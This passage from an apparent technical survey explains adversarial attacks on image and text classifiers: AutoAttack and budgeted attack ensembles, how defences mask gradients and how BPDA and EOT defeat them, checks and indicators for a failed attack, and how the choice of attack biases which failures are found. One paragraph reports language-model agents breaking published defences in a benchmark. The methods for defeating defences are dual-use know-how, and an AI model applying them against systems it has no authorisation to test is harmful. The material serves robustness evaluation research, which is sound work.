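4. Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 forward passes and no gradients.

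An image that none of the four attacks breaks takes about 9,700 passes. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so the total number of passes depends on the model. Suppose a network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 images correctly, and 5,500, 5,100 and 5,090 remain after the first three attacks. The four stages then take up to 1.8, 9.9, 13.8 and 25.5 million passes, for a total of about 51 million. Square Attack uses half of these, although very few of the remaining images can still be broken. If the network had no robustness, the first attack would break nearly all the images, and the full evaluation would take less than 2 million passes.

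The four attacks compensate for one another's weaknesses. The first two use different losses, so a model whose scores make the cross-entropy gradient vanish may still fail under DLR. FAB searches for the decision boundary instead of maximizing the loss, and Square Attack still works when the gradients are useless. In AttackBench, AdvLib's FAB averaged 97.8 in ℓ∞ on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks, close to the best attacks. On the fifth, which obscures its gradients, it scored 0.6, while AdvLib's APGD scored 95.8. Testers usually don't know in advance whether a network obscures its gradients.

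### Combinations with an adjustable budget

AutoAttack has a fixed procedure and tests one perturbation limit at a time. The combinations of minimum-norm attacks in Scionis and colleagues, described in the previous section, come in three sizes of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, and each run gives the whole curve of accuracy across limits. The researchers recorded up to 7,566 passes for AutoAttack at a single limit. This is probably an average per image on the most robust model, since AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it succeeds.

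The attacks in each combination complement one another, much as AutoAttack's do. For ℓ∞, the 4,000-pass combination gives 800 passes to FMN and 800 to a minimum-norm version of APGD with cross-entropy. The remaining 2,400 go to the same version of APGD with DLR, mostly for restarts. The selection procedure often selected another start over a longer run.

The scores below are averages over the 13 networks held out from selection. They use AttackBench's optimality formula, with the best-known curve taken from the whole pool of attacks.

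| Norm | AutoAttack | Combination, 4,000 passes | Combination, 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.9 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.6 |

With 12,000 passes, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. Tripling the budget from 4,000 passes helped most in ℓ1, where it raised the count from 8 networks to 13. In ℓ∞ the count rose only from 9 to 10.

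Two features of the comparison favour the new combinations. Their attacks come from the pool that defines the best-known curve, so an error that only AutoAttack finds may not count in its favour. Because AutoAttack gives only one point per run, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten limits and connected the results with straight lines, which only approximate its true curve. The ℓ∞ differences are small enough for either effect to matter. The ℓ2 advantage is better supported because it is larger and appears on 12 of the 13 networks even at 4,000 passes.

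For a tester who needs the whole curve, the methods differ more clearly in compute than in scores. Ten AutoAttack runs on a robust model, one per limit, can take tens of thousands of passes per image, while the smallest combination takes 4,000. A tester who needs only one limit can run AutoAttack once, and it includes a gradient-free attack, which the combinations lack.

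## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

An attack that finds no errors may have failed, often because of gradient masking. In gradient masking, adversarial examples exist within the perturbation limit, but the model's gradients do not lead to them. A tester can run several different attacks, as AutoAttack does, and can also check for the failure directly, which starts with knowing how gradients become useless.

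### How a model can hide its gradients

Multiplying all the scores by a large constant does not move the decision boundary, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as in the cat picture example from the section on single-step attacks. The table shows the effect of this scaling on that section's linear example, treating the margin of 2.5 + 4a + 3b as the difference between two class scores.

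| Scale | Margin | Probability of the wrong class | Largest derivative of the loss | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.076 | 0.30 | 0.357 |
| 10 | 25 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.357 |
| 100 | 250 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹ | 0 after rounding | 0.357 |

The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so multiplying the scores by 100 makes the gradient round to zero, and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. Dividing the scores by 100 lets the attack succeed again with a step of 0.4.

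*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. It describes three forms and a way to overcome each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because of numerical problems like those in the table or because the defence contains an operation without a useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become six ones and four zeros, so the derivative between them is zero. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real operation on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the operation returns a cleaned-up copy of the image, as JPEG compression does, the attacker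 can compute the backward pass as if the image were unchanged. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that add randomness when they classify. Suppose a derivative has a true average of 1 but a standard deviation of 10 between runs. A single sample then has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 25 samples gives the right sign 69% of the time, and averaging 400 gives it about 98% of the time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) does this averaging at every step of the attack. One defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its developers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack with EOT and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they counted an image as broken only if the classifier got it wrong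 ten times out of ten.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in very deep computations, such as a defence that runs a long optimisation loop on the image before classifying it. The backward pass multiplies one factor per stage, so over 500 stages, factors of 0.9 give a product of about 10⁻²³ and factors of 1.1 give about 5 × 10²⁰. An attacker can use BPDA too, or avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged.

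### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation unintentionally masked its gradients by saturating the softmax. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a network, dividing its scores by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. They used its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size, again at temperature T. They then classified new images with the second network at a temperature of 1.

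In "Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks", the researchers tested defensive distillation with their own targeted ℓ0 attack, which makes large changes to the most influential pixels and stops after 112 pixels. They made 900 attempts each on MNIST and CIFAR-10, pairing each of 100 images with nine wrong classes. At a distillation temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The reported average number of pixels needed for an error on MNIST rose from 1.55% of the image to 14.08%. The attack stops at 14.3% of the image, so the second figure probably reflects mostly failed runs that reached the limit.

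Papernot and colleagues took the small gradients to mean that the network had become smoother. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. They had shown that, for fixed scores, a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to the input, and they expected the weights to preserve this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood FGSM.

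The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that a network trained at T = 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger, which offsets the division by T. The scores' absolute values added up to 5.8 on average in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. At a temperature of 1, scores this large saturate the softmax.

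Carlini and Wagner made three changes to the original attack. They repaired the gradients by dividing the scores by T before the softmax, and they took gradients of the resulting probabilities. They ranked pixels by the difference between the effect on the target class and the effect on the others, where the original attack used a product. They also chose pixels one at a time instead of in pairs, which made the search much faster.

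| Attack on MNIST | Success, ordinary network | Success, distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 95.89% | 0.45% |
| Modified attack | 86% | 96.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks | 100% | 100% |

The last row comes from the later paper in which Carlini and Wagner introduced their minimum-norm attacks. They concluded that distillation adds almost no value, although the distances they measured are consistent with a small effect. With random targets, the average ℓ2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. FGSM still failed on distilled networks after they divided the scores by T, and they could not explain why. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) later acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant.

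### When more steps reverse the verdict

An attack can also fail on a model with usable gradients because the tester stops it too soon. Adversarial logit pairing, for example, extends adversarial training with a penalty that pulls together the scores of an image and its adversarial version. Its developers reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks at a limit of 16/255. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for many more steps at the same limit and measured 0.6% accuracy.

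The same thing happened with ensemble diversity, a defence that trains several networks to disagree with one another. Its original evaluation used 10 steps of PGD. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports that the ensemble's accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images was 48% under that evaluation and 0% with 100 steps.

### How often published defences failed

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, under the limits the original papers set. They could not push the other two, both forms of adversarial training, below their claimed robustness.

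*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defences in 2017 were tested with an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. By 2018 about a third were, and by 2020 nearly all new defences were. Yet Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques to reduce the accuracy of all thirteen defences they studied, in most cases to that of an undefended baseline model. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing the attack to suit the new one.

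Athalye and colleagues covered every eligible paper from one conference, so seven in nine is a fair estimate of how common the problem was there. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate different ideas, so their thirteen out of thirteen does not estimate the failure rate across the field. It does show that independent reviewers and a sincere attempt at an adaptive attack were not enough to catch these errors.

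Uesato and colleagues offer an explanation for why such failures are so common. A developer who selects models by measured risk can end up choosing one for its robustness or for its obscurity, their term for the gap between true and measured risk. Obscurity has more room to affect the choice when the attack is weak. Suppose model A has a true robust accuracy of 45% and model B has 10%, but the attack overstates A's accuracy by 2 points and B's by 50. The developer measures 47% for A and 60% for B, and keeps model B.

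Training on an attack's own examples makes a network more likely to resist that attack without becoming robust to others, as catastrophic overfitting showed for FGSM. Thermometer encoding, combined with adversarial training against an attack made for the encoded inputs, was reported to reach 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30% with BPDA. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust while appearing to improve it. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were weaker than adversarial training alone.

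### Checks on a failed attack

A tester can look for signs that an attack has failed without knowing how the defence works. The checks below are ordered roughly from the comparison that takes the least work to the closest inspection of a single run, except that the last check needs only the record of the loss.

1. Compare one step with many. At the same limit, an iterated attack should break at least as many inputs as FGSM. If FGSM does better, the iterated search is probably stuck in a local optimum or has a badly chosen step size. Passing rules out only a gross failure of this kind.
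2. Remove the perturbation limit. The attack could then turn any image into one from another class, so it should succeed on every input. Anything below 100% proves that it misses errors that certainly exist. FGSM on the two-variable function from the earlier sections fails this check, since no step length produces an error. Passing rules out a search that cannot reach an error at any distance.
3. Run an attack that does not use the model's gradients. It can transfer examples from another network, search by queries, or sample 100,000 or more random points within the limit. If it breaks inputs that the gradient attack missed, the gradients are misleading. Thermometer encoding gave itself away here, because transferred examples reduced its accuracy to 67% when the white-box attack had left it at 80%. Passing is weaker evidence, since gradient-free attacks have trouble with large inputs and may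 miss the same errors.
4. Raise the limit in stages. Success should grow substantially. A flat curve suggests that the attack is not using the extra room, as happens when a zero gradient keeps it at the starting point. Passing rules out a search that ignores the limit, but not one that finds only the easier errors.
5. Plot the loss against the step number. If it is still rising at the last step, the run was too short, as in the evaluation of ensemble diversity. A flat curve rules out simple lack of time, though the search may have settled in a poor local optimum.

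Athalye and colleagues published all of these signs except the last, listing random sampling separately, and cautioned that the list might not cover every case of masking. Many later papers still treated it as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defense adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add, and its developers had reported that it showed none of the signs.

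Popovic and colleagues trained a network on 100 ImageNet classes with adversarial training at a limit of 4/255. Under 10 steps of PGD with five restarts, accuracy was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with one version of it. When the attack used EOT, averaging 25 gradients at each step, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, which turned an apparent gain of about 10 points into a loss of about 6. All five versions of the noise that they tested on this network showed the same reversal under PGD, so a randomised model needs an attack with EOT in addition to the checks above. They add that even this may not reveal every case.

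### Six automatic indicators

A tester has to remember these checks and interpret the results. Pintor and colleagues turned similar ideas into six measurements that a program can make during an ordinary attack.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is zero or cannot be computed | Use BPDA or bypass the unstable component |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by an average of 10% or more at 100 random points very close to the input | Average over the noise with EOT |
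| Silent success | The search passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that is not one | Keep the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The example fools a simplified copy of the model but not the full defence | Attack every component of the defence |
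| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack finds no error even without a perturbation limit | Change the loss |

The fourth indicator uses the best loss found so far, written here so that lower is better for the attacker. If this loss falls from 4.0 to 1.0 over the whole run and from 1.2 to 1.0 in the last ten steps, those steps account for 0.2/3.0, or 6.7%, of the total decrease, and the indicator triggers.

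Silent success is a bug in the attack code. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries, all of which returned the last point of a run even when an earlier point had caused the model to make an error. Any defence tested with that code may have looked more robust than it was.

The tester computes the gradient and stability indicators on a few images before the main attack, because a problem there would waste the compute spent on the full run. After the attack, the tester checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If none of these indicators triggers and the attack still fails, the tester reruns it on a small sample without the limit on perturbation size.

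Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, applied the repairs that the indicators suggested, and measured robust accuracy again. They also ran APGD with cross-entropy and with the DLR loss. The table gives the lower of the two APGD results.

| Defence | Original evaluation | Lower APGD result | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
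| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% |

Every original evaluation triggered at least two indicators. The evaluation of k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, triggered four, because tiny changes to the input alter which outputs are kept and make the loss change abruptly. No indicators triggered for an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. Pintor and colleagues regarded the accuracies of these two networks under attack, 0% and 48% respectively, as reliable.

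On four of the seven defences, APGD came within two points of the repaired attack without any diagnosis, provided the tester ran it with both the cross-entropy and DLR losses. Accuracy on the distilled network was 99% with cross-entropy alone, and accuracy on "Turning a weakness into a strength", a method for detecting adversarial inputs, was 68% with DLR alone. APGD fell well short on the two defences with unstable losses and on JPEG compression, where it had to attack a copy of the model without the compression step. Diagnosis was most useful on these three because running the same attack again would not have fixed the problem.

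The experiment is a favourable test of the indicators. Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because earlier work had shown their evaluations to be wrong, and they set the two numerical thresholds using the same models. The result on deep neural rejection is stronger evidence, since nobody had broken that defence before and some of the same researchers had designed it.

Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six more recent image classifiers, five of them from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The unconstrained attack failed on at least 2 of 10 images for every model, and on all 10 for one of them. They call these evaluations unreliable, but they did not report a stronger attack that lowered the accuracy of any of the six, so the size of the error, if there is one, is unknown. The absence of a warning also does not prove that a model is robust. They compare the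 indicators to software tests, which can reveal known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has none.

### Whether adaptive attacks can be standardised

Fixing transfer failure or unconstrained attack failure requires a new loss or a better copy of the defence, and Pintor and colleagues offer no automatic way to find either. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated at all. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they tested. For each one, they read the paper and the code, formed a hypothesis about why the original evaluation might have failed, built an attack to test it, and revised the attack after seeing the result.

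Some of their advice applies to any test. They recommend starting with plain gradient descent on the full defence and adding complexity only when that fails. They also warn about loss functions that don't track whether the attack succeeds. If a correctly classified input can have the highest loss within the perturbation limit, even a perfect optimiser may fail to find an adversarial example, and checking the gradients would not reveal the cause.

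If the result depends on the attacker's skill, robust accuracy partly measures that skill. The same reported accuracy is stronger evidence of robustness when an experienced attacker spent weeks on the defence than when its developers spent an afternoon on it. A fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out the defence-specific adjustments that broke many of these defences.

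Researchers have since automated parts of the work. Pintor and colleagues describe Adaptive AutoAttack, a 2021 system that tries different attacks, settings and losses on a given defence. It outperformed AutoAttack but took much more computation. It can choose only among components its designers supplied, so someone still has to read the defence and form a hypothesis.

Language models might be able to do that step. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they can break published defences when given the paper and the code. The agent that did best on simplified, exercise-style defences broke 75% of them, but only 13% of the defences with real research code. The gap suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working with untidy research code, which human attackers also have to do. Language models have improved a great deal since these tests, so current systems could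 probably break more of the defences.

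## How the choice of attack shapes the failures found in classifiers

Two attacks may find different failures in the same classifier even when both work properly. The choice of attack could bias how many failures a tester finds, which inputs they occur on, and what kind of failures they are (the wrong class, the model's confidence in it, and the pattern of the change to the input). These biases can occur separately. Two attacks might each cause the classifier to mislabel 50 of 100 images with no images in common, or cause it to mislabel the same 50 images but assign them different wrong classes.

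### How many failures

The choice of attack affects how many failures a test finds. FGSM misses errors that PGD finds, and no attack in AttackBench was the best in every norm. Repeating one attack from many random starting points may add little variety. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) measured how far apart an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's class scores were at different starting points around the same image. For points drawn uniformly from the allowed region, the average distance was only 0.38, so most restarts began from nearly the same output.

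Their alternative spreads out the scores instead of the pixels. For each restart, it draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class, takes two gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the scores, and starts PGD from the resulting image. For the cat picture from the first section, weights of −0.5 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.9 for "fox" would start the search where "fox" has gained on "cat". The next draw might favour "dog". This method raised the average distance between scores to 6.41.

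With 20 restarts and the same total computation, the new starting points lowered measured accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on CIFAR-10, from 43.5% to 42.3% on ImageNet, and only from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 result took 400 steps per image, while a carefully tuned PGD attack had used 180,000 steps per image and left accuracy at 44.51%. On this network, the starting points therefore mattered more than the length of the search.

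### Which images are vulnerable

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, tested whether the same images are vulnerable to different attacks. They call an image attackable if the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction is below a strict threshold, and robust if it is above a looser one. For each attack, they ranked the images in a validation set by this size, then compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

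FGSM and PGD produced very similar rankings, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.95 across three networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). FGSM's rankings were also close to those from attacks that use other norms, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and about the same for L-BFGS.

They then trained a small network to predict which images were attackable, using only FGSM distances on the three networks, and tested it on new images, a fourth network and PGD. In predicting which images were attackable on all four networks, it had an F1 score of 0.777 on CIFAR-10 and 0.893 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.754 and 0.871 for the best predictions based on the classifiers' confidence. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are truly attackable with the share of attackable images that are flagged. The predictor's advantage is small,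 but what it learned from FGSM did carry over to PGD.

Similar rankings do not show that the distances are correct. FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and L-BFGS all rely on gradients at or near the original image, so they could all miss the same nearby error. The agreement may also be weaker on models with masked gradients, where FGSM and PGD can give very different results.

*Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (Pestana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) suggests that vulnerability also depends partly on the image. It compared ImageNet-style photographs chosen for their resistance to attack with non-robust ones. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01, an undefended MobileNet network kept 89.0% accuracy on the resistant photographs under FGSM and 55.4% under PGD, compared with 12.8% and 0% on the non-robust ones. A defence tested mainly on resistant images would therefore look more effective than it is.

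Some of their other figures are hard to believe. Two networks have higher accuracy under FGSM than on the original resistant photographs. For the same two networks, DDN left accuracy on those photographs at 100% after 20, 40 and 60 steps. DDN has no fixed limit on perturbation size and should eventually succeed, so by the checks in the previous section, the attack probably failed. The FGSM and PGD results on MobileNet are more plausible, but they can't show how DDN would have ranked the images.

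### Which texts are vulnerable

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the experiment on text and got a very different result. They used film reviews labelled as positive or negative and tweets labelled with one of six emotions. They trained the predictor on three language classifiers attacked with TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms, and tested it on a fourth attacked with BAE, which takes replacements from a language model. None of these word-replacement attacks uses gradients.

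The table compares the two studies. Where a cell has two F1 scores, they are for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 or for reviews and tweets.

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Attack used to train the predictor | FGSM | TextFooler |
| Attack used to test it | PGD | BAE |
| Rank correlation between the two attacks | 0.84 to 0.95 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| Predictor's F1 score | 0.777, 0.893 | 0.555, 0.582 |
| Best F1 score from confidence | 0.754, 0.871 | 0.555, 0.583 |

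When TextFooler was also the test attack, the text predictor beat the confidence baselines, scoring 0.281 against 0.110 on reviews and 0.435 against 0.300 on tweets. When the test attack was BAE, it no longer beat them. Scores are higher under BAE because more texts counted as attackable, so they should only be compared within the same test.

All three methods had an F1 score of 0.555 on the reviews, which is what a predictor that flagged every review would score if 38% of them were attackable. The methods probably did flag every review, because the researchers chose the cutoff that gave each method its best F1 score, and flagging everything gives the best F1 score when a predictor has no useful information.

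Raina and Gales also attacked the reviews with two more methods, PWWS and an improved genetic algorithm. Each of the four attacks succeeded on 61% to 85% of the reviews that the classifiers had initially got right, and at least one attack succeeded on 96% to 98%. For the classifier BERT, the best single attack reached 80.7% and all four together reached 96.1%. The combined figure would have been 80.7% if the attacks had all broken the same reviews, and about 99.7% if their successes had been independent. The actual figure is much closer to the second, although more reviews resisted all four attacks than independence would predict.

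The predictor partly carried over to BAE for robust reviews, where it scored 0.250 against 0.129 for the better confidence method. It did not carry over for tweets, where it scored 0.002. The text results are strong evidence that the inputs vulnerable to one attack can differ from those vulnerable to another, but they come from word-replacement attacks on two small classification tasks.

### The search and the permitted changes

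Raina and Gales suggest that the text attacks give different results because they permit different changes. TextFooler replaces words with others that are close in a numerical representation of meaning, BAE uses words that a language model predicts are plausible in context, and PWWS uses synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. One attack may therefore find an error that another cannot.

Suppose one review changes class only if "decent" becomes "tolerable", and another only if "slow" becomes "patient". If TextFooler permits only the first of these replacements and BAE only the second, each attack will break a different review, even if both try every option they have. A better search would not help either attack find the failure it misses because, in the terms of the first section, the two attacks are solving different problems.

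The attacks also measure distance differently. TextFooler limits changes in the meaning of individual words and of the whole text, while BAE limits only changes in the meaning of the whole text. The low rank correlations could therefore come from the permitted replacements, the distance measures, the search algorithms or some combination. Running the attacks with the same replacements and distance measure would have isolated the effect of the search, but Raina and Gales did not do this.

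Comparing FGSM with PGD better isolates the effect of the search algorithm, because both search the same ℓ∞ region. Their close agreement suggests that the algorithm has little effect on which images look vulnerable, at least on networks with usable gradients. Their agreement with attacks in other norms suggests that the choice of norm also has a limited effect on how images rank by vulnerability. A norm limit still lets an attack change any pixel, whereas restricting a text attack to a list of synonyms can make an error impossible to reach.

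### What kind of failure

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, so it usually finds one that the model easily confuses with the correct class. The margin loss encourages this by raising the score of the highest-scoring wrong class while lowering the score of the correct one. If only one confusion would be dangerous, a targeted attack is a better test, because an untargeted attack may never produce that confusion.

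The classifier's confidence in the wrong class depends largely on when the attack stops. In the linear example from the section on single-step attacks, a minimum-norm attack stops at the boundary, where the wrong class has a probability of 50%. A fixed-budget attack raises that probability to 73% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 and to 99% at a limit of 1. All three results come from the same model, so low confidence under a minimum-norm attack does not rule out high-confidence errors.

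The norm affects how the change is distributed across the inputs. The same linear model has weights of 4 and 3 on its two inputs. Its nearest error is at (−0.625, 0) in ℓ1, (−0.4, −0.3) in ℓ2 and (−0.357, −0.357) in ℓ∞. The ℓ1 solution changes only the input with the larger weight, while the ℓ∞ solution changes both inputs equally.

In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) tested whether these patterns are distinctive enough to identify the attack. They attacked an undefended ImageNet network with FGSM, ℓ∞ PGD, ℓ2 PGD and Square Attack, each at four perturbation limits, and with a universal patch, a conspicuous printed pattern. They then trained another network to identify which of the 17 combinations of attack and limit had been used.

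| Input to the second network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The exact perturbation | 99.4% |
| An estimate of the perturbation, from JPEG compression | 85.05% |
| The attacked image | 54.84% |

Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. To estimate the perturbation, the researchers compressed the attacked image as a JPEG and subtracted the result from the attacked image. This works because compression removes much of the perturbation. Small perturbations were harder to identify. When the researchers added four smaller perturbation limits for ℓ2 PGD, accuracy fell to 72.11% with the JPEG estimates but stayed at 97.18% with the exact perturbations.

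A network could identify attacks almost perfectly from the patterns they leave in images, without learning anything about why the attacked model made its mistakes. For instance, FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly the maximum amount allowed, while Square Attack changes square patches. Nearly perfect identification therefore does not mean that each attack exposes a different weakness in the model.

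The wrong classes were much more alike across attacks. Nicholson and Emanuele plotted the wrong labels that ℓ∞ PGD and Square Attack produced for each class, to check whether their second network might be using the wrong label to identify the attack. Both attacks most often made the classifier label a tench as a barracouta, another fish, and the pattern was similar for the other classes and perturbation limits. They concluded that the wrong labels depend mainly on the model's decision boundaries. This is the best evidence here on wrong classes, but it covers only two attacks on one undefended network, and they judged the similarity from plots without measuring it.

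### Comparing two models

The choice of attack can also change which of two models looks more robust, even when every attack is perfect. Suppose that, for each model, a tester knows the exact distance from each of four inputs to the nearest error.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to the nearest error | 1, 1, 9, 9 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Robust accuracy at a limit of 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at a limit of 5 | 50% | 0% |
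| Median distance | 5 | 4 |

Model B looks more robust than model A under a fixed-budget attack with a limit of 2. Model A looks more robust under the same attack with a limit of 5, and also under a minimum-norm attack summarised by the median. These results are all correct but measure different things, and a plot of robust accuracy against the limit would show all of them.

An imperfect search can change the order again. If an attack measures the distances on A correctly but overestimates every distance on B by 50%, B's distances appear to be 6. B then appears more robust than A at both limits and appears to have the larger median.

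### Comparing groups of inputs

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) compared one model's robustness across groups of inputs in *Fairness Through Robustness*. A classifier can be equally accurate on two groups but have one of them much closer to its decision boundary, so small input changes cause more errors in that group. They call this robustness bias. For each group, they plotted the share of images that were both correctly classified and farther from the boundary than each threshold. They then compared the area under that curve with the area for all images outside the group.

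One study used DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack to measure distances to the decision boundary on five standard network architectures. It divided five versions of image datasets into 151 groups by class label or, for photographs of faces, by labels for gender and race. Across the 755 combinations of group and architecture, the two attacks agreed in 708 (94%) on whether the group was more or less robust than the rest.

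This is useful because DeepFool often overestimates distances by a lot, as earlier sections showed. The direction of a group difference can still be correct if the errors are similar across groups. The size of the difference is less reliable, and agreement on direction doesn't show that either attack measured the size well.

Nanda and colleagues checked the attacks against exact answers using logistic regression, whose boundaries are flat enough for direct calculation. Each attack matched the exact direction of the difference in robustness for 125 of the 151 groups, or 83%. That is lower than expected for DeepFool, which should be almost exact on a linear model. Some of the disagreements may come from groups with nearly equal robustness, where a tiny error is enough to reverse the direction.

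Nanda and colleagues also tried randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a distance within which the combined prediction is very likely to stay the same. It agreed with the exact direction for 101 groups, or 67%. Smoothing changes the classifier before measuring it, so part of the disagreement doesn't reflect the quality of the measurement. The researchers therefore caution against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison with attacks.

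On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, networks trained to predict a person's age group tended to be less robust on images labelled as showing Black people. Both attacks, as well as smoothing, indicated differences by race, although their size varied between networks. The researchers stress that predicting age from a face is a flawed task and that they used it only to demonstrate the method. The finding does not depend much on which of the two attacks is used, but both search for small ℓ2 changes, so it may not hold for blur, bad lighting or other changes in real photographs.

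### Attacks that the defence has not met

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested models against much more varied changes. They trained 48 models adversarially and tested them on eight attacks, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet for the main results. Besides ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, they used five that work differently:

- Elastic bends the image by moving pixels to nearby positions.
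- JPEG changes the frequency values that the image format stores.
- Fog adjusts the settings of an algorithm that draws fog.
- Snow adjusts the brightness and direction of artificial snowflakes.
- Gabor covers the image with a striped, textured noise.

All of these attacks search with gradients, so they differ mainly in the changes they permit. To check that the search itself mattered, the researchers compared optimised fog and snow with random versions, which barely affected the classifiers. The optimised snow was lighter than the random snow but caused more errors.

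A limit of 8 means something different for fog than for pixel values, so the researchers scored each attack A relative to the best known defence against it:

UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies under A at six sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies from adversarial training against A at those sizes)

A model would score 75 if its accuracies added up to 240 and those of the best adversarially trained models added up to 320. The score for unforeseen attacks is the average over ℓ1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. The table shows some of the results, with limits on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

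| Training | Accuracy on original images | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen-attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, limit 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, limit 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, limit 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, limit 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

A tester who used only ℓ∞ attacks would choose the model trained at an ℓ∞ limit of 16 over the one trained with ℓ2. The ℓ2 model does better on the other six attacks by a wide margin. Training at larger ℓ∞ limits raised the ℓ∞ score at first but lowered the score on unforeseen attacks. Kang and colleagues conclude that these models fitted the ℓ∞ attack at the expense of robustness to other changes.

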